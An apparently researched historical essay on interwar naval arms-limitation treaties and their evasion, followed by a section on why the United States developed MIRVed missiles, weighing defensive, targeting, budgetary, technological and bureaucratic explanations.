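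The amount of scrapping is easy to exaggerate. Maurer and Maurer write that the three powers agreed under the treaty to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, but The Spectator (1921) reported the same number a week after Hughes's speech, months before the delegates settled the final list. Of the 66 ships in Hughes's proposal, 44 were older vessels, and Britain had already scrapped some of those. Two of the Japanese ships were only stocks of material. The most valuable ships on the list were the fifteen that the United States was building. It completed two as battleships and two as carriers, and gave up the other eleven.

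The savings are uncertain for a similar reason. British naval spending had already fallen from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million in 1920–21. At the Admiralty's prices, building two ships instead of the eight it had requested saved about £63 million, or three-quarters of a year's naval budget. But it is doubtful that the government would have paid for all eight, since it had approved only preparatory work on four. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted slow, steady construction instead of a pause because idle shipyards would lose their capacity to build battleships. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, overruled him, and according to Naval Gazing, the pause did terrible damage to the British shipbuilding industry.

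France committed the plainest breach in capital ships. In December 1936, already over its allowance, it added another 35,000 tons. The treaty had less than three weeks left to run, according to Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty*. When Britain complained, the French government pointed to Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany.

The United States stretched the rules on carriers. Its engineers could not turn the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga into good carriers within the 33,000-ton limit, so the navy also claimed a 3,000-ton allowance for extra protection. It listed each ship at 33,000 tons, but the true figure was 36,000, according to Naval Gazing. The legal argument was weak because the allowance was for rebuilding ships that a navy had retained, and these two were unfinished.

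Naval Gazing also accuses Japan of extensive cheating on tonnage, though its main example is a class of cruisers. It guesses that a navy could hide perhaps 30 per cent extra weight by falsifying a ship's reported draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline. On a 35,000-ton battleship, that would be more than 10,000 tons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Governments had to tell one another the displacement and main dimensions of each new ship, but not of each old ship they rebuilt. Outsiders could therefore check the number of ships far more reliably than the weight of each ship.

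### Why battleships suited a treaty

In 1922 the three largest navies kept only fifty capital ships between them, few enough to list by name. A battleship took years to build, on an open slipway in a large yard, and could not train or fight without being seen. The treaty let a navy start building a replacement seventeen years after completing the old ship, but not finish it until twenty years after. On that timetable, a government that secretly planned an extra battleship could expect its rivals to have roughly three years to notice and respond.

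Battle fleets were also easier to compare than other forces. Hall explains that the number of battleships a navy needed depended mainly on how many its opponent had, so rough parity could make both sides feel secure. For this reason, Beatty accepted equality with the United States in battleships, but he would not accept a ratio for cruisers because Britain needed them to protect its trade routes regardless of how many its rivals had.

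Battleships had no civilian use, but Hughes's original plan left naval aircraft unlimited because countries could so easily adapt them from commercial types. Some naval officers already suspected that the capital ship no longer decided who controlled the sea. A British government inquiry heard that argument in 1921 but did not find enough evidence to call the battleship obsolete.

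## Where did naval competition go after Washington?

The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. These fast warships, smaller than battleships, scouted for the fleet, protected merchant shipping and hunted the enemy's. The treaty capped each new cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and within a few years the major navies were building to exactly those limits. *More With Less* (2024), a student article published by StMU Research Scholars at St Mary's University in Texas, says the maximum came to be treated as the minimum.

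The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) explains why. Navies felt they had to own these cruisers because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them. A navy that built smaller ships risked meeting larger ones. Britain, which needed many cruisers, built two of a smaller, 8,250-ton version. It estimated in 1929 that six ships of this type would cost £10.8 million, slightly less than five full-sized ships.

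### What designers did with 10,000 tons

Three early classes show how differently navies could use the same allowance.

| | Pensacola (United States) | Kent (Britain) | Myoko (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main guns | ten 8-inch | eight 8-inch | ten 7.9-inch |
| Side protection | 2.5–4 inches | 1 inch, with up to 4 inches around the ammunition | 4 inches |
| Deck over machinery | 1–1.75 inches | 1.25 inches | 1.4 inches |
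| Top speed | 32.5 knots | 31.5 knots | 35.5 knots |
| Torpedo tubes | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Standard displacement as built | 9,100 tons | about 9,800 tons | 11,633 tons |

Britain wanted ships that could patrol distant trade routes alone, so its designers chose a long, roomy hull and accepted sides that could stop only shell splinters. The Americans put some of their guns in triple turrets. Fewer turrets allow a shorter hull, which saves weight for armour but needs more engine power to reach the same speed. American yards also welded parts of the hull, and Japanese designers made the armour carry some of the hull's structural load instead of hanging it on the outside. Britain's Kent-class cruisers first went to sea without their aircraft catapults and with lighter anti-aircraft guns than planned.

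The Americans feared exceeding the treaty's tonnage limit and cut too much weight, leaving Pensacola 900 tons under. The New Orleans class, begun in 1931, complied with the same treaty and used nearly all of that margin. It had one gun fewer than Pensacola but was much better protected, with turret armour up to 8 inches thick instead of 2.5.

Japan's Myoko class was about 16 per cent over the 10,000-ton limit. Some of the excess was probably an accident of fitting too much into the hull, since the extra weight cut the ships' range from 8,000 to 7,000 nautical miles. The British tried harder to stay within the limit. They designed a lighter mounting for the Kent class's 4-inch guns, and when they added armour in the 1930s they removed a deck from the stern of two ships. Even so, estimates of Kent's standard displacement after its refit run from 10,300 to 10,600 tons.

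These cruisers could all sink one another easily. The headline of Scientific American's *The Treaty Cruiser*, published in November 1926, contrasted their speed and guns with their poor protection. Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, head of the US Navy's ordnance bureau, said that an extra inch of side armour would keep out 8-inch shells over only another 1,500 to 2,000 yards of range, as quoted by StMU Research Scholars. He preferred to armour the sides against destroyers' smaller guns and save the weight.

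The U.S. Naval Institute article doubted that the type was much use. It was slower than many of the light cruisers it was supposed to catch, and its 8-inch guns fired too slowly to break up a torpedo attack. The article also blamed the treaty for creating it, arguing that European navies favoured small cruisers with 6-inch guns at the end of the war.

Cruisers would have grown even without the treaty. By 1918 Britain had launched the first of its Hawkins class, with 7.5-inch guns, and the US Navy believed that it outclassed every American cruiser. According to Shipscribe, a website that reproduces the navy's preliminary designs, American designers were working on cruisers larger than their Omaha class from 1919. A sketch on the site from November 1923 shows a ship with twelve 8-inch guns, a speed of 34 knots and almost no armour, which proved too heavy for the treaty and too expensive. The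 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, but it also made that size the target for every navy, including those that would have been content with something smaller.

The money saved on battleships did not go straight into cruisers. The United States laid down its first treaty cruiser in October 1926, more than four years after signing the Washington treaty. The Admiralty planned seventeen large cruisers for the Royal Navy but got eleven, because governments kept cutting the programme.

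### Geneva, 1927

President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to close the gap in the treaty. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes three delegations with incompatible aims. The Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with about 250,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain. The British said they needed 70 cruisers to protect trade. Japan wanted 70 per cent of its rivals' strength instead of the 60 per cent it had accepted for capital ships.

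The American figure would have allowed 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons, or 33 of 7,500. Seventy of the smaller ships would have come to 525,000 tons. Britain therefore proposed to split cruisers into two classes, limiting the heavy ones and letting navies build larger numbers of light ones, of up to 7,500 tons and with 6-inch guns.

To the Americans this looked like a plan to keep Britain's advantages and ban their own. Britain had fuelling bases along the main trade routes and could manage with small cruisers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, an American ship needed at least 9,000 tons to do the work of a British one of 6,500, simply because it had to carry more fuel. A ship that big might as well carry 8-inch guns. Britain also had many fast liners that it could arm in wartime, and 8-inch cruisers could sink them at little risk. The article suggested that this was why the British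 so disliked 8-inch cruisers.

The British made a similar offer on battleships, proposing to cut the maximum displacement from 35,000 tons to 28,500 and the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 13.5. Naval Gazing points out that Britain was the only power with 13.5-inch guns and expected to fight closer to its bases than the United States did. The same tonnage was more useful to some navies than to others, so any limit on size favoured somebody. The parties had avoided this problem in 1922 because battleships existed mainly to fight other battleships, whereas cruisers had other jobs that depended on each country's geography.

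The conference broke up without a treaty. Britain and France agreed on their own compromise in 1928, but abandoned it after the United States rejected it. Hall dates the low point of British-American relations to this period.

### The London treaty of 1930

By 1930 the Depression had made all three governments keener to save money. A new British government cancelled two heavy cruisers that January, partly as a gesture before the next conference. The London treaty then combined the British idea of two kinds of cruiser with the American idea of caps on total tonnage. Cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches were classed as heavy and the rest as light, but a light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons.

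These were the caps for the end of 1936, as NavWeaps reproduces them:

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

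Britain's fifteen heavy cruisers were the thirteen large ones that it and Australia had built or were building, plus the two smaller ones. Japan had also already built or begun all twelve of its own. The treaty therefore kept both countries from adding more, while the United States could go on building for years.

In return, Japan got roughly 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Its heavy cruisers came to 60 per cent on paper, but the United States also agreed not to finish the last two American ones until 1937 and 1938, so the figure would be about 68 per cent when the treaty expired.

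The negotiators also had to decide how much a heavy cruiser was worth in light ones. The United States could give up any of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it gave up all three, its cruiser fleet would total 338,998 tons, compared with Britain's 339,000. The negotiators seem to have worked backwards from equal totals to set the exchange rate, without trying to measure what either kind of ship could do in battle.

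American admirals disagreed over whether this was equality. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930) summarises hearings with 25 witnesses. Admiral William Pratt, soon to become the navy's professional head, supported the treaty. He held that negotiators could compare fleets by their strength in combat, which was "a definite measurable quantity", but would never agree if they brought in trade routes and merchant shipping, because each side could then add whatever helped its case. Ten other admirals thought combat strength was too narrow a test. Rear Admiral John Chase said identical ships did not serve two countries equally well. He wanted to give each navy the same tonnage and let it choose its own ships, within limits on size and gun calibre.

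Nine witnesses said the treaty would not give the United States parity with Britain by the end of 1936, and four said it would. Chase's scheme was simpler and would have spared the negotiators from comparing different kinds of ships. But it would also have left the 8-inch cruiser as the obvious choice for any navy that could afford it, which was how the competition had started.

France and Italy refused to join this part of the treaty, which worried Britain. Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause, therefore let any of the three parties exceed its caps if it judged that new construction by an outside power affected its security. That party had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

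### Fifteen guns and a capsized boat

Designers found a way around the new division between heavy and light cruisers after about a year. The treaty limited the caliber of a light cruiser's guns to 6.1 inches but did not limit their number. In October 1931 Japan laid down Mogami, a light cruiser with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. The United States followed with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns on a hull about as large as a heavy cruiser's.

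The U.S. Naval Institute article had predicted this a month before Japan laid the keel. It estimated that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast as an 8-inch gun. At that rate, fifteen 6-inch guns would fire 3.3 to 5 times as many shells a minute as nine 8-inch guns. Shell weight rises roughly with the cube of the calibre, so a 6-inch shell weighs about 42 per cent as much as an 8-inch one. The light cruiser would therefore still fire 1.4 to 2.1 times the total weight of shell a minute. The heavy cruiser kept its advantage at long range, where the smaller shells could not penetrate its armour.

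Japan declared Mogami at 8,500 tons. When the Royal Navy's chief designer heard that figure in 1935, he said the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. The true design weight was 9,500 tons, and the ship displaced 11,169 on trials. To save weight, the builders had welded an aluminium superstructure and reduced the number of boilers. The ship was still top-heavy, and firing the guns cracked welds in the hull. The Japanese navy added bulges to the sides of all four ships in the class, which slowed them by two knots.

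The designers had planned from the start for larger guns. In 1939, no longer bound by any treaty, Japan's navy began replacing each ship's five triple turrets with twin 8-inch turrets, turning four light cruisers into heavy ones. A rival counting heavy cruisers in 1936 would have missed them. The calibre limit had restricted the guns the ships carried in peacetime, but a dockyard could replace those guns far faster than it could build a new cruiser.

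Japan also used an exemption for small ships. The London treaty did not count surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their weapons or speed. Japan planned twenty torpedo boats of 535 tons, each armed like a destroyer, with three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. Together they would have added about a tenth to Japan's destroyer tonnage without counting toward its treaty limit.

One of them, Tomozuru, entered service on 24 February 1934 and capsized in a storm on 12 March. It carried too much weight too high up for such a small hull. The navy then reviewed the stability of all its recent ships and those still under construction. It rebuilt the torpedo boats with smaller guns and half as many torpedo tubes, which left them heavier and slower. It stopped at four and switched to a new design for the other sixteen it had planned.

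The treaties influenced these ships more than any others in this period. Japan might well have built large cruisers anyway, but the 600-ton threshold was its only reason to put a destroyer's weapons on a hull that could not carry them.

### Aircraft carriers

The treaties limited the total tonnage, size and guns of aircraft carriers, but not the aircraft they carried. A carrier could last twenty years, and in that time a navy could replace its aircraft several times with faster ones that flew further and carried heavier bombs, without changing the ship's official tonnage.

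The 1922 treaty had also led to some unusually large carriers, converted from capital ships. The U.S. Navy's official history describes this as perhaps an unintended result. The United States converted Lexington and Saratoga. Japan chose Akagi and Amagi, but the 1923 earthquake wrecked Amagi, so Japan converted the battleship Kaga instead.

Two navies with equal carrier tonnage could be years apart in what they could do with it. Britain had led the world in carriers in 1919 and had the same tonnage allowance as the United States, but according to StMU Research Scholars it was well behind both the United States and Japan by the late 1920s. In 1927 Japan held a large exercise with the carrier Akagi and then reorganised its naval air force, while the Royal Navy had only just managed to put one of its own officers in command of a flight of naval aircraft. In a 1929 fleet exercise, British officers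 watched the American carrier Saratoga launch a successful mock attack on the Panama Canal.

Few people at the time thought this was the main measure. The U.S. Naval Institute article of 1931 judged carriers largely by their ability to fight off a cruiser. It noted that treaty cruisers could outgun almost all of them and recommended that future carriers carry 8-inch guns. It favored a hybrid, a light cruiser with a flight deck. The London treaty let each of its three main parties fit such decks to up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, but the US Navy never built such a ship.

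The 1930 London treaty did close one gap by covering carriers of any size. The Washington definition had covered only those above 10,000 tons, and in 1929 Japan had begun building one, Ryujo, that it meant to keep below that figure. The 1936 treaty reduced the maximum size of a carrier to 23,000 tons and the maximum gun to 6.1 inches. It also required governments to tell one another roughly how many aircraft each new ship would carry, but it did not limit the number.

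The treaties helped naval aviation by stopping battleship construction and supplying four big hulls for conversion to carriers, but they probably did not cause its rise. Britain had carriers before 1922, aircraft were improving everywhere for reasons unrelated to naval limits, and the United States advanced while Britain fell behind under identical terms. Akagi and Kaga, whose tonnage had counted against Japan's limit for years, were among the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Their tonnage would have given little indication of what their aircraft could do by then.

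### Japan leaves

Japanese naval officers had never accepted a limit of 60 per cent of American strength, because they calculated that they needed 70 per cent to win a decisive battle in their own waters. American planners had independently reached the same figure, StMU Research Scholars note, and wanted to keep Japan below it, so no ratio could satisfy both navies. Through the 1920s and early 1930s the officers who opposed the treaties gained control of the Japanese navy, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty.

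At the conference that opened in London in December 1935, Japan proposed abolishing battleships and carriers as offensive weapons and demanded equality in cruisers and smaller ships. Britain and the United States refused to change the ratios, and Japan withdrew. Only Britain, the United States and France signed the treaty of March 1936. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty no longer limited total tonnage, but he called both omissions unavoidable (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

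A cap on total tonnage requires states to agree on their relative strength, while a maximum ship size or gun calibre can be the same for everyone. The three signatories could therefore keep the limits on quality after the argument over ratios had ended the limits on quantity.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (full text at NavWeaps) still allowed battleships of 35,000 tons but cut their maximum gun from 16 inches to 14. Before 1943, the signatories would build no more heavy cruisers, no light cruisers above 8,000 tons, and no capital ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons. Without the last rule, a navy could have brought back the heavy cruiser by giving it slightly larger guns and calling it a capital ship.

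The treaty also required much more openness. Each government had to send the others its building programme every year and the details of each ship, including its designed speed and horsepower, at least four months before laying the keel. If it changed the design in an important way before then, the four months started again.

### How the escape clauses worked

The signatories knew that outsiders might ignore all this, so they wrote in several ways to loosen the limits:

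- The 14-inch gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept it by 1 April 1937.
- A signatory could resume building cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns, if it thought that another power's cruiser construction threatened its security.
- If an outsider built or authorised a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits, any signatory could exceed them as far as its security required. It first had to notify the others and consult them for three months.
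- A signatory at war could suspend any of its obligations.

Another clause let a government change its building programme for other reasons, but not because a fellow signatory was building within the limits.

The limit on gun size was the first to fail. Japan would not accept 14 inches, so the maximum returned to 16. The United States had planned its new North Carolina class around 14-inch guns and switched to nine 16-inch ones. Britain, which had proposed the lower limit, had already committed its King George V class to it and could not change without delaying the ships. The clause applied equally to both countries, but it helped the United States more because it had waited to commit to a gun size.

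The limit on size rose next. In November 1937 Japan secretly laid down Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. Early in 1938 the three signatories asked Japan whether it was exceeding 35,000 tons, and it declined to say. They invoked the clause on outsiders, and in June they agreed on a new maximum of 45,000 tons. They still did not know how large the Japanese ships were, and the new maximum was about 19,000 tons too low to match Yamato.

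These clauses kept the three signatories under a common limit for a little longer, and perhaps made governments more willing to sign. But they could not restrain Japan. They also depended on finding out what countries outside the treaty were building, and the exchange of plans covered only the countries that had agreed to it.

### What the navies would have built anyway

By then a new generation of battleships was coming whether or not Japan stayed. Italy had laid down two in 1934, and France had answered with one in 1935. Germany had started Gneisenau before its 1935 agreement with Britain allowed it to build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength. Most of the battleships kept in 1922 were approaching the age at which the treaty allowed navies to replace them. The building pause had postponed this construction, and extending it again would have been difficult.

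The treaties' effect on the total size of fleets is less certain. The U.S. Naval Institute article argued in 1931 that the treaty cruiser was raising overall costs by forcing navies to adapt their other ships too. Naval Gazing doubts that the British and American fleets would have been much larger without the treaties, because neither government would have paid for another race. Britain's repeated cuts to its cruiser programme support this view. Naval Gazing adds that the caps may even have helped the admirals during the Depression, since they could ask for money to build up to an agreed figure. Japan, however, set out after 1930 to fill every category to the limit and to invest in weapons that the treaty did not limit, so the caps probably did hold down the size of its fleet until it left.

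Cheating made the limits less valuable but not worthless. Naval Gazing argues that it was better to face a supposed 10,000-ton cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. Japan's Myoko-class cruisers, at 11,633 tons each, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit but carried guns of the permitted size.

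## Why did the United States build MIRVs?

A long-range missile burns its main engines for only a few minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space and falls back to earth, so its speed and direction when the engines stop largely determine where it lands. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small extra stage, the bus, which has its own guidance and motor. The bus turns to the right heading, releases one warhead, changes its speed or direction slightly, and releases the next. On a flight of 10,000 kilometres, one extra metre per second carries a warhead about 6 kilometres further. Small adjustments can therefore send warheads to targets far apart, within an area that engineers call the missile's footprint.

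The same sensitivity makes a bus hard to build, since a velocity error of a tenth of a metre per second puts a warhead about 600 metres off target. The warheads also had to be small and light, and a smaller warhead has to land closer to a protected target. The distance at which a blast can crush a given structure grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield. Each Minuteman III warhead had about a seventh of the yield of the Minuteman II's single warhead, so it had to land almost twice as close to a silo to be as likely to destroy it. In 1970 it could not do so. Green and Long, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describe the first Minuteman III as only marginally more accurate than its predecessor. A new guidance system doubled its accuracy later in the decade.

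### From clusters to separate targets

Scattering several warheads around a single target is much simpler than aiming each at a different one. The Navy chose this arrangement, called MRV (multiple re-entry vehicle), for its Polaris A-3 submarine missile in 1959. It gave a defender more warheads to shoot at, but each missile could still attack only one target.

Ruchonnet's *MIRV* (1976) traces how the United States went on to aim one missile's warheads at separate targets. It is a classified history from the Livermore laboratory, which worked on the Minuteman III's warhead, and the government released a heavily censored copy in 1997. Ruchonnet had no reason to belittle the weapon, but he took his dates from the programme's own papers. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, a commentary on the history, identifies 1962 as the key year. By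 then the laboratories were designing small thermonuclear warheads, and space engineers were learning to launch several satellites into different orbits from one vehicle.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Engineers at the Convair company consider putting several warheads or decoys on the Atlas missile. |
| 1958 | A Pentagon committee lists multiple warheads among the ways to overload a missile defence. |
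| 1962 | The idea of aiming each warhead separately takes shape. |
| June 1964 | The Pentagon approves a new warhead package, the Mark 12, for Minuteman II, still as an MRV. |
| Autumn 1964 | A budget review backs a MIRV version. In November the Navy receives orders to design MIRVs into its next missile, later named Poseidon. |
| April 1965 | Minuteman MIRV gets the go-ahead. |
| March 1966 | The Pentagon authorises Minuteman III, with a larger third stage. |
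| August 1968 | Minuteman III and Poseidon make their first test flights. |
| June 1970 | The first ten Minuteman IIIs become operational, though the one in Hotel-02 does not go on alert until August. |
| 1971 | Poseidon enters service. |

### Soviet defences or Soviet targets?

The usual explanation is that the United States built MIRVs to get past Soviet missile defences. A defence has only so many interceptors, and its radars can track only so many objects at once, so enough warheads arriving together will overwhelm it. MIRVs could also approach the same target on paths far enough apart that one interceptor would not destroy several of them.

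American planners were worrying about Soviet missile defences before anyone proposed a MIRV. In August 1961 a Pentagon study warned that the Soviet Union might upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to intercept warheads. According to the study, nearly the whole planned Minuteman and Polaris force could prove ineffective unless Minuteman's spent rocket stage separated from its warhead. That October the Soviet defence minister announced that his country had solved the problem of destroying rockets in flight.

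The Americans knew very little about the Soviet missile defence system. In 1961 the president's science advisers noted that planners were modelling it on an American interceptor, Nike-Zeus. In January 1965 the highest projection that officials considered plausible was that the Soviet Union would have 2,000 long-range interceptors by 1971 and 8,000 short-range ones by the mid-1970s. A study the next month defended such figures on the grounds that an estimate meant to test whether the United States could still retaliate should deliberately err on the high side. The study also had to assume that new Soviet launch sites were for missile defence, though they might have been for shooting down aircraft.

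In *The Origin of MIRV*, Leitenberg argues, against the usual explanation, that the main purpose was to cover more targets. He relies largely on what two officials told Congress. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, testified in 1968 that planners in 1961–62 had identified more targets than there were Minuteman missiles, and had split the payload to cover them. He said they saw only later that the same idea would work against defences. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, denied that MIRV was a response to Galosh, the Soviet missile defence system around Moscow, saying that Congress had been funding MIRV research before anyone knew Galosh existed.

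Laird's dates are weaker evidence than Leitenberg suggests. They show that MIRV came before the discovery of one system, but the Pentagon had been planning against Soviet defences since 1958. Foster also changed his emphasis. Krepon recounts in *Why MIRV?* that in 1969 Foster described MIRV to a House committee as a hedge against Soviet defences, and suggested that it could become negotiable if the Soviet Union turned out not to be protecting its cities.

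There is still a strong case that the United States built MIRVs to hit more targets. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared a single 10-megaton warhead with ten 50-kiloton warheads for Congress. The ten small warheads had a twentieth of the total explosive power, but they could destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected military sites. Against hardened silos they were only 1.2 to 1.7 times as effective.

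Those figures also bear on a more alarming explanation, that the United States wanted MIRVs to destroy Soviet missiles in a first strike. From early on, some officials wanted a weapon that could attack silos, but the missile they deployed in 1970 was not yet good at it. Ruchonnet lists a better first-strike capability among the advantages of MIRVs, and the Navy's orders of November 1964 made hitting hardened targets a goal. But he also writes that the Mark 12 was for the time being suited only to unprotected targets. In 1963–64 analysts had good coordinates for only about a tenth of the 70 or so Soviet launch pads they knew of.

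### The cap on missiles at home

The United States had capped its missile force years before it signed a treaty. By the mid-1960s, according to Green and Long, it had publicly settled on 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary until early 1968, judged weapons by what they achieved for their cost and resisted Air Force demands for more Minutemen.

MIRVs made it possible to add warheads without adding missiles. Putting three warheads on each of 550 missiles gave the Air Force 1,100 more warheads than putting one on each. To add that many with single-warhead missiles, it would have had to build another 1,100 silos and more than double its ICBM force. Having fewer silos also lowered maintenance costs. The drawback, as Ruchonnet notes, was that an attacker had fewer targets to hit.

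The United States capped its own number of missiles without a treaty, which diverted the demand for more firepower into what each missile carried. SALT I cannot have started this process, because the United States approved the MIRV programme seven years before the 1972 freeze on launchers.

Cost explains why the Pentagon chose MIRVs over more missiles, but not why it wanted so many more warheads. Ruchonnet says that the cap on missiles left no alternative to MIRVs, but the cap was also partly a result of the MIRV programme. McNamara liked MIRVs because they weakened the Air Force's case for raising the cap, and keeping it at 1,054 missiles would have been harder for him without them.

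### Did the technology make it inevitable?

Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore laboratory and then Pentagon research, doubted that anyone could have stopped MIRV with an administrative decision. In *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, he traced the weapon to several separate lines of work. He argued that if officials had blocked one, engineers would have reached much the same result by another.

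The space programme was his best example. In June 1960 a rocket stage called Able-Star put two satellites into orbit on one launch, using a compressed spring to push them apart. A later vehicle, Transtage, worked almost exactly like a MIRV bus, though its designers had not been trying to improve missiles. On 16 June 1966 it released eight communications satellites in three minutes, adding a little speed between releases.

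The dates fit this account only in part. Able-Star flew before anyone had worked out the MIRV concept, and it showed that an engine could restart in space. But Transtage released its eight satellites fourteen months after the Pentagon had approved MIRV for Minuteman. That flight cannot have prompted the decision, though it may have reassured the bus's designers.

Leitenberg also points to the Soviet Union, whose Venus probes showed early in the 1960s that it could eject a second vehicle from a satellite in orbit, a rudimentary form of the same technology. Yet the first Soviet MIRVs did not enter service until the mid-1970s. He concludes that technology made MIRVs possible but does not explain why they were built, and that York had treated developing a weapon and deploying it as one decision.

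Minuteman's third stage is another example of technology that was proposed before there was a use for it. A company that made Minuteman engines had long urged the Air Force, without success, to buy a wider, more powerful stage. The MIRV plan approved in 1965 did not include it, which is probably why the plan allowed only two warheads per missile. The Pentagon accepted the bigger stage in 1966, after it became clear that the missile could then carry a third warhead, more fuel for the bus and more devices to confuse defences.

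Technology mattered more by ruling out other choices. The Air Force had hoped to fool Soviet radars with decoys, but a good decoy has to behave like a warhead deep into the atmosphere while weighing much less, and engineers never managed this for Minuteman. A study in August 1963 found that real warheads were usually a better use of the weight anyway, unless the defence could intercept many hundreds or even thousands of objects. The missile, whose size was fixed in 1958, was too small to carry several large warheads, so the laboratories' work on small ones was essential.

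York attributed MIRVs partly to technology, but he also thought that several of the arguments for deploying them would have been enough by themselves. Ruchonnet largely agrees. He answers "probably yes" to whether the United States would have adopted MIRVs purely to get past defences, and gives the same answer for the need to have more warheads.

### The offices that wanted it

In *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975), Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued that a country's own military organisations shape its weapons more than its rival's actions do. Air Force leaders opposed splitting the missile's payload until the mid-1960s, which contradicts a simple version of this view, in which the Air Force invented MIRVs to get a more powerful missile.

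Generals Curtis LeMay and John McConnell, who had both held senior posts in Strategic Air Command, preferred large warheads because a big explosion makes up for poor accuracy and uncertain target coordinates, and because nobody had yet shown that a bus would work. Some Air Force staff also feared that accepting MIRVs would weaken their case for more missiles, as McNamara hoped it would. But the service's missile development organisation liked multiple warheads and had been studying them since 1961.

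The programme's early history looks like a series of compromises between these groups. In August 1962 the plan for the Mark 12 was two alternative single warheads, one light and one heavy. That December the Pentagon's research office intervened, and the light version became a warhead for use in clusters. The heavy version continued under a new name until January 1968, which gave supporters of high-yield warheads a project to work on while the MIRV went ahead.

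The Navy's missile office got permission in November 1963 to plan a successor to Polaris for use against defended cities, and work was only beginning the following summer. In November 1964 civilian defence officials told the office to include MIRVs and better guidance. Leitenberg cites the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who found that few people even inside the programme understood how far these additions might change the missile's purpose. The Navy and the Air Force were also supposed to share the Mark 12, an arrangement McNamara favoured to save money. They disagreed over how much radiation it should withstand, and the Navy ended up with a smaller warhead of its own. The new missile, Poseidon, could carry up to fourteen of them.

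The civilians in the Pentagon were therefore the most important supporters of MIRVs when the decision was made. Leitenberg reports that Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, helped to persuade the military of their advantages. McNamara also used MIRVs to argue against missile defences. York recalls that in 1967 McNamara tried to talk the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, out of building missile defences, partly by arguing that MIRVs could overcome any defence fairly cheaply.

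Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), one of the most detailed studies of the decision, attributes it to an interplay of technical opportunity, bureaucratic politics, the preferences of senior officials and uncertainty about what the Soviet Union was doing. This explanation fits the record better than any of the simpler ones. Soviet defences and a growing list of targets created the demand, the domestic cap on missile numbers made MIRVs the cheap way to meet it, and the technology was ready at about the right time. Different offices could also support the weapon for different reasons. McNamara wanted it so that he could refuse requests for more missiles, while much of the military came to want it because more warheads could destroy more targets.

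Green and Long think such domestic explanations are overstated, and they put more weight on competition with the Soviet Union. But their evidence comes from the Nixon, Ford and Carter years, after the original decision, so it does more to explain why the United States kept improving its MIRVs than why it first built them.

### What happened when the Soviet defences stayed small

The highest American projection had been that the Soviet Union would deploy thousands of interceptors across the country. In the early 1970s it deployed 64, all around Moscow, and in 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited both sides' defences. If MIRVs had been only a hedge against Soviet defences, the United States could then have given them up.

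Washington looked at a ban on MIRVs in 1969–70, before the first missiles went on alert, but did not stop the programme or the deployments that followed. The physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the government on weapons, later said that officials had not really considered giving MIRVs up. They argued that the Soviet Union would never accept a ban when the United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviets had not. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that President Nixon thought the United States should at least keep a lead in quality if it could not regain its lead in numbers.

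By then its supporters could also point to Soviet missile production, which was running at 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the SALT I negotiations. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) quotes him, along with a 1985 essay in which Laird described MIRVs as a cheap way to modernise the force, a source of more surviving warheads after a Soviet attack and a hedge against Soviet defences. In 1969, however, Laird had told the Senate that the programme had nothing to do with Galosh. His 1985 account is probably closer to how the administration thought, but it was also convenient for him to list every reason once the weapon was in service.

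Congress did delay one improvement. In April 1969 Laird asked for money to make Poseidon significantly more accurate, which would mainly have helped it destroy hardened targets. He withdrew the request under Senate pressure, and when the administration tried again the next year, Congress removed the money. The delay lasted until 1973, when a new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, started further work on accuracy. Congress could refuse the extra accuracy without giving up Poseidon, its multiple warheads or the other purposes they served.

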